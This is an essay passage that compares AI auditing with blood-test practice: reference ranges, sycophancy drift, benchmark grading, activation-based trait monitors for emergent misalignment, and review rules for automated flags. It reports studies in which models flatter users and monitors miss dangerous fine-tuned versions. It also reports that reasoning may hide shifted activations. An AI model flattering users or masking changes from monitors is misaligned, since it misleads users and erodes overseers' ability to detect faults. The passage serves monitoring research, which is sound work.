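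The smallest possible unit is the conversation. *PhyloLM* (2024), a method for drawing family trees of models, treats each model as a population, with contexts as genes and the possible next tokens as gene variants. A range built from one system's conversations can pick out a strange answer for review, but it is poor at detecting drift. If a chatbot used to side with people in the wrong in 30% of conversations and now does so in 50%, the rate has changed but each answer is still of a familiar kind.

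The deployment is the best counterpart to the patient for detecting drift, because people use deployments and silent updates change them. Its conversations then correspond to blood samples. A population range would require many independent deployments, and two chatbots running the same snapshot are not independent.

### How many independent models there are

There are many AI models, but many of them are related. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models from 36 developers. Seven developers supplied 122 of the models, and Alibaba alone supplied 36. Some models from different developers were also related. For example, one of NVIDIA's entries is a modified version of Meta's Llama, and one of DeepSeek's is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1.

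Laboratories want at least 120 healthy people for each reference interval. If each of the 36 developers counted as one independent subject, the chance that all 36 results lay above the true 2.5th percentile would be 0.975³⁶, or about 40%, so the sample could not place a lower limit with any confidence. Only a handful of these developers build leading models, so a range for leading models alone would be based on far fewer subjects.

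Developers do not always disclose that one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests for detecting such links. The tests reliably distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones among 21 models with the same architecture, drawn from six separately trained families. They also confirmed that a leaked Mistral model was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. The tests require access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot run them on the closed models that most people use.

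Models from different companies may still resemble one another, because they learn from much the same internet text and from similar human feedback. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

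These figures probably overstate the dependence. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so unrelated test-takers would also agree more than a third of the time. And if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Other evidence has similar problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who each gave one fixed probability for every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if their probabilities differed.

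*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that 25 models often gave closely similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Pairs in general passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity, but Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle whether the models have converged. The 36 developers therefore count as fewer than 36 independent subjects, though nobody knows how many fewer.

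### Faults that every model shares

Laboratories exclude people who are ill when they build a reference interval. There is no agreed test for a healthy model, and the obvious candidates conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a strict model can look healthy on one benchmark and unhealthy on another. One of their methods flags a model if its pattern of answers is more unusual than that of 90% of the group. They describe the 90% as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would needlessly re-examine. This threshold can identify rare patterns but can't determine whether they are harmful.

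A reference range drawn from existing models will include any fault that most of them share. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models, on average, found the writer not at fault in 51% of them.

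If Cheng and colleagues had compared the 11 models only with one another, a rate of about 50% would have looked normal. They found the problem only because they also had human verdicts to compare with, much as ferritin tests can reveal iron deficiency in a group of apparently healthy volunteers. But they note that these verdicts probably reflect American norms, and they do not present them as ideal behaviour for a model.

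A population range is even less reliable when the whole group changes. Suppose that this year the leading models side with a user who is in the wrong in 20–40% of cases. Over the next year, every provider trains its model on user ratings, which reward agreement, and each model's rate rises by 20 percentage points. An auditor who recalculates the range now gets 40–60%, and no model stands out because each has kept its position among its peers. If one provider had kept its model at 30%, that model would fall outside the new range and look abnormal, although it was the only one that had not changed.

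An auditor who had kept the old range or compared each model with its own earlier results would have noticed the change. Neither comparison would show whether 30% was acceptable in the first place.

The scenario is plausible because providers share the incentive behind it. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated flattering replies about 9% better than replies that agreed with the human verdict. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A provider that trains on such ratings will tend to make its model more flattering, and its competitors have the same kind of ratings.

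### How much models differ from one another

Even a large population of healthy, independent models would be a poor basis for judging any one of them if the models differ widely. On the questions about self-interest, the Qwen model gave the acceptable answer about 96% of the time and a small Llama model about 63%. Repeat tests of the same model typically differed by about 3 points. A range that included both models would have to run from at least 63% to 96%, so Qwen could fall by 30 points, about ten times the usual difference between repeat tests, and still be within it.

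These figures give a rough index of individuality. A typical difference of 3 points between two tests implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for one test. Two models 33 points apart have a standard deviation of about 23. The index is the ratio of the first standard deviation to the second, about 0.1, which is well below the 0.6 under which population ranges start to miss changes in an individual. This estimate rests on only two small models, and leading models may be closer together.

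The larger sample also suggests that models are highly individual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models and found that a 40-question test could tell the two models apart on at least one of the eight benchmarks in 99.5% of pairs. In the other 41 pairs, the two models had similar overall scores but still got different results on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 questions.

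They also compared one model's answers on a truthfulness test with those the same service had given under the same name two months earlier. The results differed on 33.6% of questions, compared with the 2.0% they expected from repeated sampling. Across the services they tested repeatedly, the median rate of self-disagreement on that test was 25%. The 33.6% difference was therefore a large change for this service, though it would have looked unremarkable against the median.

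An auditor hardly needs a population of models, because a single model can supply so much data. A patient gives one tube of blood per visit, so a laboratory may wait years for five results, while a model can answer thousands of questions in a day. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots. If a model gives the acceptable answer to 96% of 1,000 unrelated questions, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points.

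The formula for personal ranges in blood tests leads to the same conclusion. With standard deviations of 23 points between models and 2 points within one model, a single earlier result gets a weight of 0.99 in the estimate of a model's usual level, compared with 0.92 for creatinine. The population would therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate after one round of testing.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue for giving each AI system its own profile, tied to a version and monitored over time, instead of a place in a ranking. However, thousands of conversations with one model are still a sample of one model. They show what is usual for that model, so an auditor can detect a change. If a model had flattered its users since its release, the flattery would be part of its stable profile, and an auditor looking only for changes would miss it.

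### Grading against reference models

People compare AI models with one another, which works for some purposes. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, to help people choose a model. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, goes further by grading each system against reference models in its AILuminate safety benchmark, currently at v1.0.

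*AILuminate* (2025) describes an official test for each language, with 12,000 confidential prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. A group of AI models checks every answer against a written standard, and the system's score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. MLCommons then divides this score by a reference system's score to get the grade.

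The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores so that at least two accessible systems earn "Good" or better. The grades below show the effect of small models improving and the reference score falling from 1% to 0.5%.

| Grade | Violations relative to the reference | If the reference scores 1% | If the reference scores 0.5% |
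|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison: at most 0.1% of answers | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half as many | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.25% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 0.5–1.5% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times as many | 1.5–3% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 3% or more | 1.5% or more |

A system that violates the standard in 1% of its answers drops from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. MLCommons intends this, because it expects the reference to improve and wants grading to become stricter as it does. It requires developers to label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete, and anyone who quotes a grade must give the version number and the date they retrieved it. Stricter grading helps buyers compare a system with today's alternatives, but an auditor looking for drift would have to ignore the grade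 and compare the underlying percentages.

The grades also do not reflect changes that all systems share. If every system, including the reference, doubled its violations, each ratio would stay the same. The only grade a system could lose is "Excellent", which does not depend on the reference.

Relative grading has one technical advantage, which is that much of the error in checking answers cancels in the ratio. MLCommons designed the group of AI models that checks the answers to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly marks many acceptable answers as violations, including some from the reference system. This error does not cancel under the fixed threshold for the top grade, which allows violations in 0.1% of answers, or 12 in 12,000. If the checkers wrongly marked one acceptable answer in 500, a flawless system would appear to have 24 violations and miss the top grade. None of the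 15 systems in the English results, mostly models from 2024, earned it.

A newer part of the project compares each system with itself. MLCommons's draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, measures how far a system's safety falls from its ordinary level under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that safety fell in every model tested this way. A ranking of the models under attack would not have shown that all of them had become less safe.

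### Limits from a written specification

The 0.1% threshold resembles a decision limit because it does not depend on how other models behave. An operator can set more such limits by writing down what its system should and should not do and choosing how many failures to tolerate. These limits can be used even when there are few independent models to compare with, or when those models share the same faults. If an operator specifies that its chatbot should not tell people they were right when they were plainly wrong, a 50% rate of doing so is a failure even if every competitor has the same rate.

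Testing whether a violation rate is below a low limit takes many prompts, but AI systems can easily supply the answers. If a system violated its specification in 0.1% of answers, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent answers would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none in 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1% on prompts of that kind.

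A specification is weaker than a medical decision limit because it records only what its writers want, not what happens to people on either side of the limit. For flattery, the closest to the medical kind of evidence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those given the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. This is evidence of harm, but an experiment with only two models cannot show at what rate of flattery the harm begins. Any numerical limit on flattery would for now be a judgment, like a hospital's choice of critical values.

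Limits work best where people agree on the right answer and any failure matters, as with instructions for making weapons, leaks of private data, or attempts to resist being shut down. Kaplan similarly keeps only questions whose acceptable answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. A limit could also apply to telling both parties to a quarrel that they are not at fault, at least where one of them clearly is, because a tester can see the contradiction without consulting other models.

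Ranges suit behaviour that has no single correct level, such as the length of replies, their tone, or how often the system asks a clarifying question. It would be hard to justify specifying an average reply length of 180 words, but a sudden drop from 180 to 90 could break software or annoy users. The useful range comes from the deployment's own past behaviour, because the drop would affect those users even if a competitor's replies had always been short.

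Checking refusals for drift requires both fixed limits and comparison with the system's past behavior. An operator can limit how many harmful requests the system answers and how many harmless ones it refuses, but many requests fall between the two, and reasonable people disagree about them. For those, an auditor can only check whether the system still refuses about as often as it did before. Comparison with the past is also useful where a limit exists. If leaks of private data rose from 0.01% to 0.09% of answers, the system would still meet a limit of 0.1%, although leaks had become nine times as common.

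## Reading many measurements together as a panel

Ranges and limits apply to one measurement at a time, but doctors read a blood count as a whole. A haemoglobin of 100 g/L shows that a woman is anaemic, but not why. The other measurements help to narrow down the cause, which matters because iron tablets cure one kind of anaemia and do nothing for another.

### Cell size and the causes of anaemia

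Doctors look next at mean cell volume, which is normally between 80 and 100 femtolitres. Developing red cells need iron to make haemoglobin, and when iron runs short the bone marrow produces small cells. Thalassaemia, an inherited fault in making the protein part of haemoglobin, has the same effect. Developing cells also need vitamin B12 and folate to copy their DNA, and without enough of either they divide late and come out large. When haemoglobin is low, small cells therefore suggest iron deficiency or thalassaemia, and large cells suggest a lack of B12 or folate. If the cells are normal-sized, the cause may be something else, such as recent bleeding or a long-term illness.

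Red cell distribution width, the spread of cell sizes, helps to distinguish iron deficiency from mild thalassaemia, the two main causes of small red cells. Someone with mild thalassaemia has made small cells since birth, so the cells are usually about equally small. In iron deficiency, new small cells circulate alongside older ones of normal size, so the spread is wide.

Dugdale (2006) built a computer model of this process in *Predicting iron and folate deficiency anaemias from standard blood testing*. The model tracks red cells by the day the marrow made them and removes each day's cells after 120 days, roughly how long a red cell lives. Dugdale ran it with a normal iron supply, then cut daily production by a quarter and the average size of new cells from 90 to 60 femtolitres.

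| Days of iron-deficient production | Haemoglobin (g/L) | Mean cell volume (fL) | Spread of cell sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 90 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 130 | 86 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 111 | 80 | 21.3 |
| 80 | 91 | 72 | 23.5 |
| 120 | 64 | 60 | 11.7 |

The spread passes its upper limit of 15% within 20 days, but haemoglobin takes more than 50 days to fall below 110 g/L, the lower limit Dugdale used. By day 120 every normal cell has died and only small ones remain, so the spread is normal again although the anaemia is severe. In practice, people with iron deficiency anaemia nearly always have cells of uneven size, probably because their iron supply varies instead of dropping once and staying low. But the model shows why a doctor shouldn't read the spread without the haemoglobin.

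A month without enough folate also widens the spread of red cell sizes, to 21%, while haemoglobin and mean cell volume stay within their normal ranges. The slight rise in mean cell volume distinguishes this case from early iron deficiency, in which it falls.

Dugdale could work out these patterns because physiologists already knew how fast the marrow makes red cells, how long the cells last and how a shortage affects their size. Without that knowledge, a wide spread of cell sizes with normal haemoglobin would be only an unusual combination.

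### When two causes overlap

The patterns are less clear when a patient has more than one problem. If iron deficiency makes some cells small and B12 deficiency makes others large, the average size can look normal. *Anaemia and its association with iron, vitamin B12 and folate deficiency* (Erdoğan, Doğan Tiryaki and colleagues, 2026) covers the blood counts of 240,613 Turkish children. Among anaemic children whose average cell size was normal, 53.7% had at least two deficiencies.

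Not all of these children had two causes of anaemia. More than half of all the children tested for B12 had a low level, and low B12 did not make anaemia more likely after adjustment for iron, age and sex. Still, 67% of children low in both iron and B12 had red cells of at least normal size, compared with 57% of those low in iron alone, which fits the idea that the two deficiencies partly cancel each other's effects on cell size.

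Variation in red cell size can point to a deficiency even when the average size is normal. In *Causes of Anemia in Polish Older Population*, nearly 40% of people with deficiency anaemia and a normal average cell size had cells of uneven size. Checking both measures would still have missed the other 60% or so.

Doctors have also tried to turn patterns into simple rules. The Mentzer index divides mean cell volume by the red cell count in millions per microlitre. Iron deficiency lowers both numbers, while people with mild thalassaemia make plenty of cells, so a result below 13 suggests thalassaemia. At day 120 of Dugdale's model the index is 60 ÷ 3.6, or about 17, which correctly suggests iron deficiency. The index is less reliable in real patients. *Diagnostic test performance of the Mentzer index* reports that, among 434 Saudi children with small cells, it identified 74% of those with the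 mild form of beta-thalassaemia and correctly ruled it out in only 63% of those without it. At least 92 of the children had both thalassaemia and iron deficiency anaemia, and a rule that chooses between the two cannot classify them correctly.

### False alarms from many tests

Each extra measurement also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a healthy person has a 0.95 chance of falling inside each range and the tests are independent, the chance of falling inside all n ranges is 0.95ⁿ. The chance of at least one abnormal result is

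$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 37% for 9 tests and 64% for 20. Jørgensen and Lind (2022), in *Blood tests*, describe a set of 40 tests that family doctors around Copenhagen can order with a few clicks. By this formula, up to 87% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result.

The formula gives too high a figure when tests are correlated. Phillips and Thompson (1980), in *Multi-Test Screening and the Chances of Being Normal*, checked it against blood chemistry results from 769 adults who reported being healthy.

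| Number of tests | People | Predicted share with an abnormal result | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 477 | 33.7% | 20.6% |
| 14 | 175 | 51.2% | 37.1% |
| 17 | 117 | 58.2% | 33.3% |

Correlation between tests does not reduce the total number of abnormal results, but it concentrates them in fewer people. Seventeen tests with 95% ranges will produce an average of 0.85 abnormal results per healthy person, however closely the tests are related. Some of the gap may instead come from the laboratories' ranges, which Phillips and Thompson doubted contained 95% of healthy people. The values in a blood count are especially closely related because the analyser calculates several of them from the others.

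The same arithmetic applies to an AI panel, which would be checked more often. If an operator checked nine independent measures every day against 95% ranges, an unchanged system would set off at least one alarm on about 135 days a year. Widening each range to about 99.4% would cut this to 18 days, but the limits would then lie 2.8 standard deviations from the mean instead of 1.96, so the operator would miss more small changes. Asking twice as many questions, which is usually practical, would shrink the standard deviation enough to bring the limits back to their original distance from the mean.

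### Odd combinations of normal values

Checking each measurement against its own range can also miss a problem that appears only in the combination. In healthy people, haemoglobin and the red cell count tend to rise and fall together. A person with fairly low haemoglobin and a fairly high red cell count may be within both ranges, yet have unusually little haemoglobin in each cell.

Statisticians detect such combinations with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of results lies from the average while allowing for how the measures normally vary together:

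$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here x is the list of a person's results, μ is the list of averages for healthy people, and Σ is a table of how much each measure varies and how closely each pair moves together. With two measures that follow bell curves, 95% of healthy people have a D² below 5.99, and their results fall inside an ellipse when plotted.

Suppose the correlation between haemoglobin and red cell count is 0.8. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.5, well inside the ellipse. Someone 1.5 below average on haemoglobin and 1.5 above on red cell count has a D² of 22.5, far outside it, although each value is as close to average as before. Conversely, someone 2.1 standard deviations above average on both is outside both ranges but inside the ellipse, with a D² of 4.9.

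Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated healthy people's results on two iron tests. Using a separate range for each test flagged about 9.5% of these people when the correlation between the tests was 0.3 and 7.8% when it was 0.8, while using a joint region for both tests flagged 5% in each case. Because the simulation included only healthy people, it shows that a joint region controls false alarms, but not that it detects disease better.

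A joint region can miss a large change in a single measure. With nine uncorrelated measures, the limit for D² rises to 16.9, so a change in only one of them has to reach 4.1 standard deviations to fall outside the region. The distance also does not show which measure moved, so an auditor would need to keep the separate readings as well.

*Homeostatic dysregulation proceeds in parallel in multiple physiological systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2015) provides stronger evidence that the distance reflects something real. Li and colleagues sorted 37 blood markers from nearly 33,000 people into six groups based on known physiology, such as blood, liver and immune function, and calculated a distance score for each group. After adjustment for age, a one-unit rise in a group's score usually went with about a 30% higher risk of death. The scores for different groups were only weakly correlated, at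 0.27 or less. When the researchers reshuffled the markers into arbitrary groups, the correlations were generally higher, because each group mixed several bodily systems.

Cohen (2015), in *Complex systems dynamics in aging*, argues that a few markers can measure the body's general state, and that the exact choice may matter little because the body's systems are so interconnected. The two findings are compatible, because almost any reasonable set of markers may show that a person is unwell, but locating the problem requires markers grouped using knowledge of the body.

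### What an AI panel could contain

The candidates for an AI panel fall into three kinds: tests of behaviour, counts from normal operation, and readings of the model's internal activity.

| Measure | How an auditor could take it | Some possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Send fixed sets of harmful and harmless requests | Retraining, a new filter, a new system prompt |
| Flattery | Put both sides of one quarrel in separate conversations | Training on user ratings, a new system prompt |
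| Honesty | Ask questions with known answers, some built on false premises | Retraining, a fault in retrieval |
| Acceptance of correction | Ask how the model would respond to being stopped or modified | Retraining, a new system prompt |
| Answer length | Count tokens | A new system prompt, a different model |
| Tool errors | Count failed calls | A change in the tool or in the model |
| Unfinished answers | Count replies that run out of tokens | Longer reasoning, a lower token limit |
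| Internal trait readings | Record activations on fixed prompts | Retraining, a new system prompt |

Operational counts are the easiest measurements to collect because they need no judge. Kaplan recorded how often a model used all its allowed tokens without answering, and reported this separately from the share of acceptable answers. Combining the two would have made a model that reasoned for too long look like one that behaved badly.

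Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want a broader profile for each AI system, which they call the "Machine Mindprint". Its eight dimensions include calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to suggestion, stability across contexts and proper use of tools. They argue that a profile can show, for example, that one model is more accurate than another but also more easily led by its users. Drift monitoring is also one of the eight dimensions, which is odd because drift is a change in the other seven. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also want the questions to keep changing, so that models cannot memorise them. An auditor then has to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones before treating a different score as drift.

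Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin are right to resist a single score. Suppose that a system's refusal of harmful requests falls by 6 percentage points while its acceptance of correction rises by 6. The average of the two does not change, but if each measure normally varies by 2 points between tests and the two are uncorrelated, D² is 9 + 9 = 18, far above the limit of 5.99. In Kaplan's first trial, for example, the overall score stayed still while two of its seven dimensions shifted.

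### Reading traits from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many traits, such as a tendency to flatter, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method that finds these directions automatically from a written description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method averages the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, then subtracts one average from the other to get a persona vector. An engineer can track how far the activations move along this vector, or subtract some of it from them to suppress the trait.

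Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined seven such directions into something close to a panel: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two sets of prompts, the direction d and the model's movement along it are

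$$d = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{\|h^+ - h^-\|}, \qquad \Delta s = (h_{\text{now}} - h_{\text{before}})\cdot d$$

where h_now and h_before are averages over 115 neutral prompts. Repeating this for every trait gives seven numbers that describe how the model has moved.

The researchers wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets and took the readings every ten training steps. They used four of the datasets to train a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings, then tested it on 468 saved versions of the models trained on the other three. They counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

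| Basis for the prediction | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The seven reduced to one score | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The one-number score failed because different conditions produced the same value. The full set of readings distinguished two versions of Llama that both scored about 0.49, although one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other did so 29.2% of the time.

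The comparison with the persona vector is less clear. The seven readings did best with a random forest, a method that can combine inputs in complicated ways. With the simple linear method used for the persona vector's figures, they missed 16.6% of dangerous versions and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Part of the improvement therefore came from the method of combining the readings.

The choice of traits also mattered. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous versions. Cohen's view that the exact choice of blood markers hardly matters does not seem to hold for activations.

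The monitor usually gave no early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm at the same check where the model's answers became dangerous, and in four it was late. Its advantage is that reading activations takes less compute than generating and judging many answers. Like the tests for related models, it works only with access to the model's internals.

### Whether a small panel can identify a fault

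A small panel works for blood partly because its measures overlap. In *The use of the white cell count and haemoglobin in combination*, 939 samples had a normal white cell count and normal haemoglobin, and in 89.6% of them the rest of the blood count was normal too. Nghiem and colleagues found similar overlap in their test data, where three traits (honesty, harmlessness and acceptance of correction) led to the same decisions as all seven. But they were looking for one known fault, and a panel for routine use would have to cover faults nobody had specified in advance.

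Their results also suggest that changes in a model can have something in common, since a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved during training. Movement along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, however, training on harmless mathematics problems moved the model in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. The common direction is therefore more like haemoglobin than cell size, because it can show that a model has changed without identifying the cause.

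The readings also meant different things in different models. When Nghiem and colleagues ranked the traits by how much each contributed to detection, the rankings for different models were almost unrelated. A monitor built on the smaller models missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After they recalibrated the monitor, it missed 16.4% of them. By contrast, a shortage of iron makes red cells small in everyone, so a doctor does not have to relearn the pattern for each patient.

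Kaplan's experiments come closer to showing a pattern with a recognisable cause. He fine-tuned a small Qwen model on either correct or subtly harmful medical advice, then tested it with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Acceptable answers | Before fine-tuning | After correct advice | After harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about self-interest | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

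Refusals fell after training on harmful advice and after training on correct advice, so a fall in refusals alone would not show which kind of training a model had received. A fall on both measures would point to the harmful advice. This pattern is tentative, because the refusal test had 35 questions and the drop after correct advice could be due to chance.

Another of his results comes from comparing the model's activations with its answers. When three-quarters of the training examples were harmful, the activations had clearly shifted, but with reasoning on, the model's answers about self-interest were almost the same as after training on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than after training on correct advice. Shifted activations with steady answers could therefore be a sign that reasoning is masking a change in the weights. Llama,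 which has no reasoning phase, did not show this mismatch.

These experiments all changed a model by fine-tuning it. A deployed system can also change in its system prompt, filters or routing, and some of these changes would affect the same measures. To find out whether a panel can tell them apart, researchers could introduce each change separately into a working system, record every measure, and ask someone who does not know which change was made to identify it from the readings. They would also have to repeat this on several models and with two changes at once, because blood count patterns are least reliable when causes are mixed.

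## Automated flags and the review that follows them

A panel is of little use if nobody has time to read it. *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification* (Starks, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital laboratory in Iowa that received 132,432 samples for blood counts in six months, or more than 700 a day. Software released most of the results without human review, which is called autoverification, and technologists reviewed 7.8% of the samples by hand. The operator of a popular chatbot has the same shortage of time for review, on a larger scale.

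### One sample's route through the laboratory

Suppose a man sees his doctor because he is tired and bruises easily. The analyser measures 3.1 billion white cells per litre, a haemoglobin of 92 g/L and 85 billion platelets per litre. It also flags possible blasts, immature white cells that normally stay in the bone marrow. Blasts in the blood can be a sign of acute leukaemia.

The low counts crossed numerical limits. The blast warning is a suspect flag, which the analyser raises when the signals from some cells resemble those of an abnormal type. A suspect flag can appear even when every count is normal.

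Laboratories have written rules for what happens next. In 2005 an international group of specialists agreed on 41 of them, which appear in the *Consensus Guidelines* of the International Society for Laboratory Hematology (ISLH). The table gives some of the rules for adults.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| White cells below 4 or above 30 billion per litre, first time | Examine a slide |
| Platelets below 100 or above 1,000 billion per litre, first time | Examine a slide |
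| Haemoglobin below 70 g/L, first time | Examine a slide |
| Possible blasts, first time | Examine a slide |
| Large change in platelets since the last result | Examine a slide |
| Large change in mean cell volume since the last result | Check the sample's condition and whose it is |

The last rule exists because a person's mean cell volume changes slowly, so a sudden jump may mean someone mislabelled a tube. Other rules deal with false readings, such as those caused by clumped platelets.

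The man's white cells, platelets and possible blasts each require a slide, but his haemoglobin does not, even though it is far below the reference interval for men. The rules are meant to select samples where examining the cells is likely to add information to the numbers, and a moderately low haemoglobin often doesn't need that examination.

Many of the rules apply only the first time a patient's result triggers them. If a technologist has already confirmed why a patient's white cells are low, another low count the next day needs no new slide unless it differs from the previous count by more than a set amount (the delta limit). ISLH lets each laboratory choose its own delta limits. These rules save work by using the patient's earlier results as a baseline.

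The software now holds the man's results. In the Iowa laboratory, some flags hold only the breakdown of white cells, while others hold everything. A critical value alone does not stop the release, because an alarming result may still be reliable.

A technologist then examines a stained smear of the man's blood under a microscope. This typically takes five to fifteen minutes, but the result takes about an hour and a half because other samples are waiting. If the technologist sees blasts, a pathologist, a doctor who specialises in laboratory diagnosis, examines the slide. The pathologist is the first person to begin making a diagnosis and may recommend a bone marrow test.

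### How often the review rules are right

Fifteen laboratories tested the consensus rules on 13,298 samples. Their staff examined a slide of every sample, including those the rules would have released, so they could count what the rules missed.

| | Slide abnormal | Slide not abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules called for a review | 1,483 | 2,476 |
| Rules did not call for a review | 386 | 8,953 |

Three measures summarise a table like this. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal samples that the rules flag, here 1,483 of 1,869, or 79%. Specificity is the share of the other samples that the rules don't flag, here 8,953 of 11,429, or 78%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged samples that are abnormal, here 1,483 of 3,959, or 37%.

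ISLH reports the 386 misses as 2.9% of all samples, but they are 21% of the samples in which there was something to find. Likewise, if an AI operator reports that a monitor misses faults in only 0.01% of conversations, the monitor may still be missing most of the faults.

*Validation of the International Consensus Group Criteria for Slide Review* (Kiya, Mamo and colleagues, 2023) tested the rules on 1,685 samples at a hospital in Ethiopia, where doctors had previously decided for themselves which samples needed a slide. Two technicians examined slides of every sample without seeing the analyser's results.

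| | Sysmex analyser | Coulter analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Samples the rules sent for review | 51% | 31.8% |
| Abnormal samples the rules missed, as a share of all samples | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Samples doctors sent for review | 49% | 25.5% |
| Abnormal samples doctors missed, as a share of all samples | 17.3% | 17.9% |

The rules had a sensitivity of 95% on the Sysmex machine and 86% on the Coulter, while the doctors' choices had calculated sensitivities of about 65% and 43%. On the Sysmex machine, the doctors requested almost as many slides as the rules triggered, so their extra misses came from choosing the wrong samples. The abnormality that the rules missed most often was uneven red cell size, which is rarely urgent.

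Blasts matter more, and standard flags can miss them too. *Detection of blasts using flags and cell population data rules* reports on a Seoul hospital's tests of 239 samples from patients with blood diseases. Blasts were present in 40 samples, and the analyser's own flags missed 11 of them. Adding nine rules based on the machine's raw measurements of cell volume and light scatter reduced the number missed to one, but raised false flags from 46 to 56. The rules may do less well elsewhere because the researchers based them partly on their own laboratory's data.

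Laboratories also loosen rules that waste time. In Iowa, the warning that most often triggered a review on its own was that immature granulocytes, the forerunners of neutrophils, made up at least 2% of white cells. Starks and colleagues checked a month of records for these warnings. In 570 samples with a reading between 2% and 5%, the reviews found some very immature cells, but only in patients whose doctors already knew about them. The laboratory raised the threshold to 5% and changed how it counted platelets. The software then released 93.5% of blood count panels, up from 87.8%, which saved roughly 2,400 hours of reviewing a year.

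The Iowa study provides little evidence about what the rules miss, because the team looked only at flagged samples. An AI operator who adjusts a monitor in this way also needs to read a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag.

### Rare faults and false alarms

About 14% of the samples in the ISLH study were abnormal. Serious faults in AI conversations are probably much rarer, and this changes what a flag means. If p is the share of conversations with a fault, the positive predictive value is

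$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

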